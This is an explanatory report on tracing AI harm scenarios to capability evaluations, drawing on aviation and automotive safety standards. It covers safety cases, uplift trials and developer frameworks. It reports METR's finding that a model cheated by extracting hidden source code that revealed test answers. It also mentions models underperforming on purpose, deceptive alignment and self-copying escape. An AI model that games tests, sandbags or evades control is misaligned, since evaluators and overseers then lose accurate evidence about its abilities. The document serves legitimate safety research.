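Testing is meant to shrink both unsafe areas. When a scenario is in Area 2, engineers either change the car, perhaps by making it slow down beside parked vehicles, or narrow its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. If the car then passes the test, the scenario moves to Area 1.

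For Area 3, carmakers first have to find the scenarios by driving long distances on public roads, running simulations with randomly varied conditions and studying accident reports. A scenario they find moves to Area 2, where they can deal with it. A successful search therefore makes the list of known problems longer at first, which a team under pressure to release may not welcome.

Nobody can count the scenarios left in Area 3, so engineers have to infer the remaining risk. Suppose the first 100,000 kilometres of test driving reveal 40 new unsafe scenarios, the next 100,000 reveal 12, and the next 100,000 reveal 3. If the test routes resemble the roads that customers use, a customer will seldom meet an unsafe scenario that the testers missed. Thousands of such scenarios could still remain, each very rare. Engineers decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and release the car when the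 evidence suggests that the remaining risk is lower. Nolte and colleagues add that carmakers must keep monitoring their cars after release, because developers can't foresee every situation. In severe cases, they say, carmakers must take the whole fleet off the road until they have a fix.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators could also grade effort by severity. They could rate the hospital scenario by its worst outcome, and require more tasks, more thorough elicitation and a reviewer from outside the team for scenarios with worse outcomes. They would need a longer scale than carmakers use, because S3 covers both a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills forty, and some AI harm scenarios involve thousands of deaths.

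Exposure is much harder to transfer. It measures how often cars are in a given situation, and a steering motor's failure isn't timed to coincide with heavy traffic. The gang in the hospital scenario would choose when and where to attack. If the model could only break into one outdated type of server, a carmaker's reasoning would give a low exposure score because few hospitals still use it, but the gang would look for a hospital that does. The gang could also attack on a public holiday, when few staff are there to respond, so a controllability score based on a normal working day would be too optimistic. Records of ordinary use don't solve this, because they mostly describe people who weren't trying to cause harm, and an unreleased model has few records.

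The car method works better for accidental harm. If the concern is patients following wrong advice about drug doses, a developer can count how often users ask about doses, then run a trial to see how many people notice a wrong answer. Those figures would be reasonable substitutes for exposure and controllability.

Where valid statistics don't exist, Van Eikema Hommes advises assuming the worst and using severity alone, as DO-178C does for software. Evaluators could do the same for deliberate misuse. In the car table, this means fixing the other scores at E4 and C3, so that S1 gives ASIL B, S2 gives C and S3 gives D. But every scenario involving deaths would then get the top level, whether the attacker needs a laptop or a state laboratory, so evaluators with limited time couldn't tell which to test first.

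A second scale that doesn't depend on accident statistics might help. Van Eikema Hommes describes one in the US military standard, which grades software by severity and by how much control the software has. An AI version could grade how much of the attack the model would carry out rather than leave to skilled people, which evaluators can estimate from the scenario. She cautions against assuming that partial control is safer, since pilots have been confused about what semi-automatic systems were doing.

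The four SOTIF areas are also useful for AI evaluation, since evaluators too have to search for dangerous behaviour that nobody has listed. But they have a much weaker argument for stopping the search. Test driving can show that the remaining unsafe scenarios are rare, which is reassuring when drivers meet them by chance. Someone attacking an AI system looks for such scenarios on purpose and can repeat or share whatever works. SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate abuse.

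## How are AI harm scenarios linked to evaluations today?

Advanced AI has no standard equivalent to DO-178C or ISO 26262. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that this leaves each developer to decide how much evidence is enough.

Developers follow a fairly uniform routine, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds, for example by holding back the release. If the model fails the tasks, developers treat it as safe to deploy in that respect.

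Several researchers have tried to write down the reasoning that connects these steps in a safety case, an assurance case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the first formal safety cases came from the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### A worked argument for cyberattacks

The fullest published example of linking AI harm scenarios to evaluations is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The template sets out an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it could not make attackers much more effective, even with no safeguards. The researchers chose this kind of claim, called an inability claim, because it is the simplest and because developers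 already relied on it, often without stating it.

1. Harm scenario: an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
2. Capability claim: the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
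3. Proxy tasks: two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by retrieving a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set is about finding weaknesses and the other about exploiting them.
4. Threshold: a score that separates apprentices from non-experts. Ideally, evaluators find it by having both kinds of people attempt the tasks with only an internet search to help them.
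5. Evaluation: the model attempts the tasks in several set-ups, such as alone, with a human supervisor, or as an assistant to a human player.
6. Decision: if the results stay below the threshold in every set-up, the claim stands and helps to support deployment, alongside similar arguments about biological weapons and loss of control.

For most of these links, Goemans and colleagues add a side-claim that must be true for the link to hold, such as "the chosen tasks are adequate". They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios may be too short. A hostile state might have private data that it could use to train the model further than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting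 thresholds low enough to leave a margin for this last problem. Side-claims and defeaters serve the same purpose as the written justifications that Romanski's company attaches to its trace links in aviation, but they also record reasons to doubt each link.

The template has a separate branch for attacks unlike any seen before, since nobody can write proxy tasks for them. For these attacks, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new turns up, and be ready to take the model offline. Carmakers do much the same for unsafe scenarios they have not yet discovered. The plan doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues note that a company has strong reasons not to shut down a product that earns money.

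They don't say how much risk is acceptable, which they leave to others who will also weigh the benefits. They also don't claim that the list of scenarios is complete, and they call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

### Finding the step that matters

A harm scenario usually has too many steps for evaluators to test them all, so they look for a bottleneck, a step at which the attacker would probably fail without help. Suppose the gang in the hospital example has these invented chances of success: 0.5 of infecting an office computer, 0.05 of getting from there to the records server, 0.8 of locking the records and 0.5 of collecting the ransom. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works 1 time in 100. A model that writes better phishing emails and raises the chance of infecting a computer to 0.9 would raise the overall chance to 1.8 in 100. A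 model that raises the chance of reaching the records server to 0.5 would raise it to 10 in 100. The evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort on movement through the network.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled the risk from nine cyberattack scenarios. They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage done, first without AI and then with it. To link the estimates to evaluations, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the estimates for one scenario would change with a model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

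Their models suggested that AI systems at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that all four quantities contributed. Evaluators who test only the bottleneck skill can therefore miss part of the increase. A model that teaches the gang nothing new might still let it attack twenty hospitals in the time it used to need for one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template, which grades attackers by skill, doesn't yet account for this.

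Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, since the experts differed widely, especially about quantities such as damage. The attempt still fills a gap, because *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had pointed out earlier that year that no cybersecurity benchmark linked specific scores to specific threats, such as ransomware attacks a model could run by itself.

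### What each link assumes

Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions that must hold before a low score is good evidence of safety. They also distinguish between people misusing a model and a model causing harm on its own.

| Assumption | Can evaluators justify it for misuse? | Can they justify it for a model acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| They have considered every route to harm | perhaps, if they can find every route that attackers could find; hard when the attacker is a state | much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
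| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task | perhaps, with a great deal of expert knowledge | unclear how; the model may succeed in ways that don't need the proxy skill |
| They have brought out the model's full ability | perhaps, if they have better access to the model than its users will | unclear how; better methods may exist, or the model may underperform on purpose |

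The second assumption is strict, because a low score is reassuring only if success on the proxy task is necessary for the harm. In the hospital example, the thirty simulated networks test whether the model can move from an office computer to the records server. If the gang could use the model to trick an administrator into giving away the server's password, it would not need to cross the network, and even a score of zero out of thirty would not show that the records were safe.

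Developers also try to anticipate future models by watching for "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for somebody to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that nobody could rigorously justify either assumption. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions with reasons, have outside experts review them, and halt development where the reasons are inadequate. Since they think many of the assumptions have no good justification today, such a rule would probably stop work on the most capable models. Requiring developers to publish their assumptions, without the automatic halt, would be much easier to adopt and would still show reviewers where to look.

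Uncertainty about each assumption also compounds. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber template whose seven components must all be true, and asked how confident someone would need to be in each. If the components are independent and confidence in each is 95 per cent, confidence in the whole fragment is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent overall requires about 99.3 per cent for each component. They doubt that anyone can be so sure of claims about future attackers, and a full safety case has far more than seven parts. Evaluators could support each claim with several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate the claim. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people from outside the company search for defeaters.

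Others have found it difficult to keep a safety case current. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that engineers in the older industries maintain one from the start of development until the system goes out of service. The cyber template, by contrast, serves a single decision about deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that would take in new evidence continuously, but it acknowledges that AI systems change faster than people can update rigorous documents and that the tools to automate the updates don't exist yet.

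### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with people

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, but they measure the harm least directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about troubleshooting laboratory work, and a developer can run it on every new model. For some years this was enough, because a model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to turn a novice into one. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Models now outperform experts on most such tests. The scores therefore no longer rule out the harm, but they do not show that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

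Agent tasks get closer to harm scenarios because the model has to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it runs commands, reads the results and tries again, as a human attacker would, and it either captures the flag or doesn't. These tasks can closely match cyberattack scenarios, since real attacks also happen on computers, although a practice network may have no staff watching for intruders. In biology, an agent on a computer can help with designs and plans, but the task can't test whether anyone could carry them out in a lab.

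Many harm scenarios describe someone doing better with a model than without it, and trials with people measure that difference. Evaluators give one group a model and the other group only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks was about 5 per cent without language models and over 17 per cent with them. On one long virology exercise, the two groups did about equally well. The accuracy gains would be a concern for harm scenarios that involve novices, unless laboratory work is the bottleneck.

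### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

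The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

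The main result is weak evidence that models don't help, because few people in either group finished. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later, more informative analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance and a more than twofold improvement, but makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

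The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived part-way through. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the trial can't show that today's models give novices little help. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate even for 2025. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph for advice. However, the trial was easier than the real scenario because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project.

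Two findings should last longer. Future trials can use the 6.6 per cent result for novices without AI as a baseline, which experts had disagreed about beforehand. And models with excellent scores on question sets were only modestly useful at the bench, so a high score needs separate evidence before it is taken as a sign of practical help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer. If so, a model that can't help a novice might still help a trained biologist. That would weaken a shortcut in the cyber template, which tests the easiest scenarios first and takes failure there as a sign that harder ones are unlikely too.

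The researcher writing for METR, who helped to run the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology question sets cost to build. He thinks the main barrier to running more such trials is a shortage of people who can organise them well, not money. Timing is also a problem, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the question sets still predict anything, and using the question sets for each release in between. This would suit a model that a company can withdraw or restrict later, but not one that it has published for download.

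Someone still has to judge how a given trial result would change real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This prediction is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it gives thresholds the link they need between a test result and a harm before the result is known.

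### What developers' documents show

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. OpenAI scored 33 and Google DeepMind 20. On risk modelling, which covers the steps from a model's abilities to a harm, Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31, while the other ten scored between 4 and 29.

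Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal steps. Meta describes an automated break-in to a well-protected company network that ends in ransom or theft. It links this scenario to the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag exercises as reliably as a professional, which would make the break-in possible. xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

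The later links are also weak. Many thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without a number, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds. None gave a full argument that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated level. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the option of judging their safeguards against those of competitors, so a release decision could depend on what another company does as well as on the model's test results.

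xAI's case shows how a threshold can come loose from the test. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded them, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. Aviation engineers would have had to keep both versions and explain the change.

These grades measure what companies promise, not what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that other graders might score some passages differently. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes quantitative risk modelling and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had graded, so its score applies to the old policy.

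Stelling and colleagues left out system cards, partly because their depth varies even within one company. Companies publish these reports with individual models, and a reader would expect them to link particular tests to particular releases. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite 2025 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among their examples of risk estimates that largely stop at measuring what a model can do. They argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. They also think that safety cases can't replace building scenarios, because the people who write safety cases don't set out to cover every scenario.

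### A link that depends on the scoring rule

Even a careful link between a harm scenario and an evaluation can fail when the model does something the evaluators didn't plan for. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named two harm scenarios, the automation of AI research and a model that copies itself and escapes control. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

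In June 2026 METR (2026) tried the same measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
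|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the test designed to support it contributed little. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

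The right scoring rule depends on the harm scenario. If the worry is that a model could take over genuine research, a stolen answer is useless, and it makes sense to count it as a failure. This could still underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. The hospital gang, however, wants a model that can get into files that somebody tried to hide. For that scenario, scoring the extracted source code as a failure discards evidence of that ability. Evaluators should therefore also send the choice of scoring rule back to whoever is responsible for the scenario, preferably before they see the results.

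## Can the requirements of a general-purpose model be listed?

Reading a trace table backwards means asking which requirement a test or a piece of code serves. This question makes sense only if the list of requirements is complete. Aviation and car engineers can at least try to complete theirs, but it is much less clear that the developers of a general-purpose model can.

### What a trace takes for granted

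Early in a project, engineers who trace requirements define a bounded function for the system, stating its inputs, its outputs and what the outputs are for. They state the conditions in which it should work, called its operational design domain. They can also argue that the requirements are complete, meaning that a system that met all of them in those conditions would do everything needed for safety.

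Safety claims about AI systems depend on similar conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, limits the main claim about a system to when it is "operating within its defined scope". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls for a statement of what is inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment and what is out of scope. It also calls for a record of how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers.

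Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking of a conventional system into three tasks, taken from the FAA's "overarching properties". "Intent" means that the specifications capture the requirements, and "correctness" means that the implementation matches the specifications. "Innocuity" means that any part of the implementation that doesn't come from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. In their example, a programmer needs a few trigonometric functions but installs a whole software library, so somebody has to show that the rest of the library does no harm.

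Let C be everything a system can do and R everything its requirements specify. Engineers read a trace backwards to look for items that are in C but not in R. They can show that these surplus items are harmless if the items are few and can be listed. The table compares three systems on this basis. The first is the braking software from the aviation example, and the second is an invented camera system that helps pilots find the runway.

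| | Braking software | Runway detector | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | turns sensor and pedal signals into a pressure command | draws the runway's outline on a camera image | responds to any text, and often runs programs |
| Operating conditions | one type of aircraft | stated light, weather, runway types and distances | whatever users and other companies connect it to |
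| Can engineers argue that the requirements are complete? | yes | yes for the output; they can describe a runway's appearance only through examples | no |
| Surplus abilities | few, and engineers can list them | hard to see inside the detector, but the only result is a wrong outline | most of what the model can do |

### Conventional avionics

According to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), the conventional process should begin with engineers listing the hazards and arguing that the list is exhaustive. They should then write requirements and show that these are consistent, complete and verifiable. The *DesCert* team tried its methods on a module of the ArduCopter drone autopilot that detects and recovers from particular kinds of failure. They wrote the high-level requirements as precise rules about inputs, states and outputs. From these rules they could generate test inputs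 and a way to judge whether the software responded correctly.

Safety assessors can argue that a list of hazards for conventional software is exhaustive by reasoning from the software's outputs. The braking software has one output, a pressure command, so they can ask what happens if the pressure is too high, too low, too early or too late. Any harm the software causes through the brakes has to come from an error in that command.

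### How a learned component keeps its trace

A runway detector is harder because nobody writes its low-level requirements. Engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outlines match the labels. SAE, the engineering society behind aviation's safety-assessment guidelines, has worked on this problem with EUROCAE in a joint committee since 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published by SAE International, analyses why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives as one of the main reasons that the detailed design the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

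The committee's answer is to put requirements on the data, the training process and the performance of the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned work of this kind, which should show that a trained component meets its requirements and will also perform well on inputs it has not met before. For the runway detector, the chain might look like this:

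1. Hazard: the aircraft lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway.
2. Operating conditions: daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways, the last six kilometres of the approach.
3. System requirement: in those conditions, the outline lies within two metres of the runway's true edges in at least 999 images out of 1,000.
4. Data requirement: the images include runways with a parallel taxiway, in every kind of light that the operating conditions allow, and the labels mark the taxiway.
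5. Data check: someone who didn't collect the images counts them and inspects a sample of the labels.
6. Test: the detector processes images from airports that were absent from its training data.

The data requirement takes the place of the low-level requirement and can be traced in both directions. An engineer who wants to delete the taxiway images to save storage can see which hazard they address. But counting the images shows only that the detector had the chance to learn to tell a runway from a taxiway. Showing that it did learn this requires a test at airports that resemble those where the aircraft will land.

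ISO/PAS 8800 is a similar document for safety-related AI in road vehicles. Nolte and colleagues apply it to their case of the pedestrian hidden between parked cars, where the trace ends in a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. They also suggest drawing the list of necessary labels from the operational design domain, since the car may have to recognise anything it meets there. They point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between the whole vehicle and its AI parts without specifying a method. The document also assumes that somebody has already written the vehicle's requirements. Their own method is a starting point, and they say that no comprehensive one exists yet.

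The committee's August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards. It can't be used if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. That would include the runway detector if a misleading outline could cause a crash and nothing else would catch the error. The draft also leaves out information security.

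Progress has been slow, partly because SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, after a second ballot, but EUROCAE has also given the end of 2026 as the target. A second edition would cover more kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

A general-purpose language model falls outside almost all of these limits. Developers train such models mostly on unlabelled text, then with reinforcement learning. The worst harms in question are far more severe than level C allows, and deliberate misuse is much closer to information security, which is excluded, than to random failure.

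### Why the backward link is empty

The detector's training is opaque, but its only output is an outline, so it can do harm only by drawing a bad one. Assessors can therefore list its hazards much as they would for the brakes, without understanding its internal numbers. A language model produces text, which may be a poem, a drug dose or a program that another computer runs. Assessors would learn little about the harm by listing the ways the text could be wrong, because the harm depends on what somebody does with it. Correct text, such as working ransomware, can also do harm.

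Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish general-purpose models from systems with a specific function. Analysts can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every environment. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls the evaluation of such models' risk and safety "intractable" unless somebody first defines their operating conditions.

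Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can move from an infected office computer to a hospital's records server, and asks which requirement this ability serves. The developer's documents might state that the model should help people write and run software. A narrow reading of that requirement doesn't cover breaking into networks, so the ability is an orphan, as is nearly everything else the model can do. A broad reading covers any skill that involves typing commands, so the ability has a parent. Reading the lift table backwards exposed one strange test among four, but doing the same here would flag either almost everything or nothing, which wouldn't tell the evaluator where to look.

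### Behaviour specifications as requirements

Some developers publish documents that look like requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an early version, a list of a few dozen prompts. One prompt instructs the model to choose the response that most respects people's privacy, property and reputation, and another to choose the less harmful of two responses but avoid preachy ones. In training, a second AI system gave feedback on how well the model's answers fitted the list. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a much longer document.

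Many of these prompts aren't requirements in the engineering sense, because they rank two answers without stating what an acceptable answer would be. Evaluators can still extract checkable statements from a behaviour specification, such as "The model declines to write ransomware". They can test that statement with a thousand differently worded requests and link it to the hospital scenario.

That link concerns what the model should do, while a capability evaluation measures what it can do. A model that declines 999 of the 1,000 requests can still write ransomware, and the gang may get it to do so by rewording the request or training the model further. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite research in which further training for an unrelated purpose accidentally weakened a model's protections. So the refusal test can support a decision that depends on safeguards, such as releasing a dangerous model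 because it reliably refuses, but not a claim that the model is unable to write ransomware.

Khlaaf objects to treating this kind of document as a safety measure at all. She regards "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as a kind of system requirement, because it states what somebody wants the system to do. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does it. In her example, a system requirement has an automated car move into the right lane before a turn, while a safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, speed up or corner by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and violate the second. A model might likewise meet the requirement "help administrators test their own networks" perfectly while helping the gang, whose members pose as administrators.

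Her distinction is less clear for documents such as Anthropic's, which include rules against doing harm as well as rules about being useful. Khlaaf anticipates this, arguing that the developer still needs a separate risk assessment because even a system that meets a well-intentioned specification can cause harm that nobody considered.

Conventional software also has requirements that don't depend on its purpose. Shankar and colleagues give the example that any program should be free from deadlock, a state in which its parts wait for one another for ever. Bloomfield and Rushby see the constitution as one template for a "generic contract" of this sort, and they would want an independent guard to enforce it rather than the AI model itself. But a tool can check for deadlock without information about the program's purpose, whereas whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked and why.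 They give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which may come from someone writing in a second language or from a plagiarist, and a guard that has only the text can't distinguish the two. They conclude that general rules built into such guards cannot provide assurance.

### Starting from losses

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need a list of everything a system can do, because they can start from the losses and work back to the hazards, as STPA does. The list of losses is short and doesn't change when the model learns something new. For example, some writers on AI safety cases concentrate on events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

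Bloomfield and Rushby's report offers some support for this. They think analysts can often foresee the hazards of AI in a particular role by asking what a careless or malicious person could do in the same position. They suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased" to HAZOP. They also think Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations. Hostile users taught it to post racist messages in less than a day.

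"Thousands of deaths" covers every route to disaster only because it doesn't mention any, so evaluators can't write a task for it. They need harm scenarios, and there is no obvious limit to the number of these. A gang that reaches the hospital's network could lock the records, alter the drug doses or switch off the ventilation, and each attack would call for different tasks. The set of scenarios also grows if a developer gives the model access to email, or if the hospital connects its pharmacy to the internet. These changes create new routes to the same losses. SOTIF's ways of searching for unknown scenarios help less here, because attackers are also searching for them.

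People also disagree about which losses belong on the list. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, ask whether training a model towards slightly the wrong goal counts as a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A definition limited to catastrophes leaves out the psychological harm that models may do by flattering their users. They think it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify, and who should decide.

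Listing losses is still useful because evaluators can then focus on scenarios that lead to one of them. But it only moves the completeness problem from functions to scenarios.

### What assurance engineers propose instead

Khlaaf would assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, rather than as a whole. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design against particular rules, and there is no standard way to approve "vehicles" in general. Assessors would describe each use in terms of its application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, the protected groups it might affect, and the organisation's assets. They would go through every category, even where they expect no risk. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise discharge letters. That function is bounded, so the hospital can write requirements for it, such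 as "the summary includes every drug in the letter". Khlaaf regards estimating the likelihood of each harm as an unsolved problem.

Setting operating conditions for a model works well for an organisation that uses the model for its own purposes. It helps much less against a criminal gang, which hasn't agreed to any conditions. Only a developer that runs the model on its own computers can enforce them, for instance by blocking accounts that scan other people's networks.

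Bloomfield and Rushby would place little trust in the model and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check by conventional means. They also note that a narrow application can remove some hazards. A medical adviser built on a language model has no need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so it can block such questions, but the same model may be available elsewhere without that restriction. They suggest that a general-purpose model should perhaps have stronger assurance than any single application because it will face more demands, though that assurance seems harder to provide.

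Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases can be useful for advanced AI, but they object that most existing ones rest on tests of the finished model. Makers of jet engines also run tests, such as firing birds into the blades, but much of the argument for an engine's safety comes from decisions engineers made while designing it. AI developers make comparable decisions, such as what to remove from the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to include these decisions and a hazard log, which is a running record of each hazard and what people have done about it.

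They also criticise how the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues handles attacks unlike any seen before. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of such attacks, without an argument connecting the two. The criticism is fair, since the open set of scenarios matters most for that claim. A plan to watch for new attacks doesn't show that there won't be any, though it may be sensible.

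Their worked example doesn't solve the problem either. To argue that a model will not lead to catastrophe, they examine two hazardous events, which they say are two of many. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't.

Their treatment of the weapons hazard suggests how a general-purpose model could have a few real requirements in the middle of the V. Part of the model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, so developers can filter the data, then train the model to refuse, then add further safeguards, after which a named person accepts the remaining risk. "The training data contains no protocols for growing dangerous viruses" is a data requirement like the one for taxiway images. It traces back to a harm scenario, and someone can check it, at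 least by sampling.

A requirement to filter material out of the training data may be met without achieving its purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that infers race from postcodes even though its developers removed race from the training data to prevent bias. A model might similarly piece together a filtered-out protocol from ordinary textbooks. The filter therefore needs its own link to a capability evaluation that tests whether the model still has the knowledge the developers tried to remove.

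## How is an open-ended situation turned into a finite set of tests?

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, think it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated cars, and that carmakers can't afford to drive enough test kilometres to prove such cars safe. They propose scenario-based testing, in which engineers describe the situations a car will meet, deliberately vary them, and document each step so that others can trace where a test came from.

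The German research project PEGASUS developed a procedure for testing automated cars, using motorway driving as its example. The project ended in June 2019, according to BASt, Germany's highway research institute. The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles rely heavily on traffic scenarios.

### From a sentence to a set of numbers

Safety analysts need to discuss a dangerous situation in ordinary language, but simulating one requires an exact number for every speed and distance. Menzel and colleagues therefore describe each situation at three levels. A functional scenario describes it in words, a logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range, and a concrete scenario fixes a single value for every parameter. The table shows an invented motorway cut-in at all three levels.

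| Level | The cut-in | Main users |
|---|---|---|
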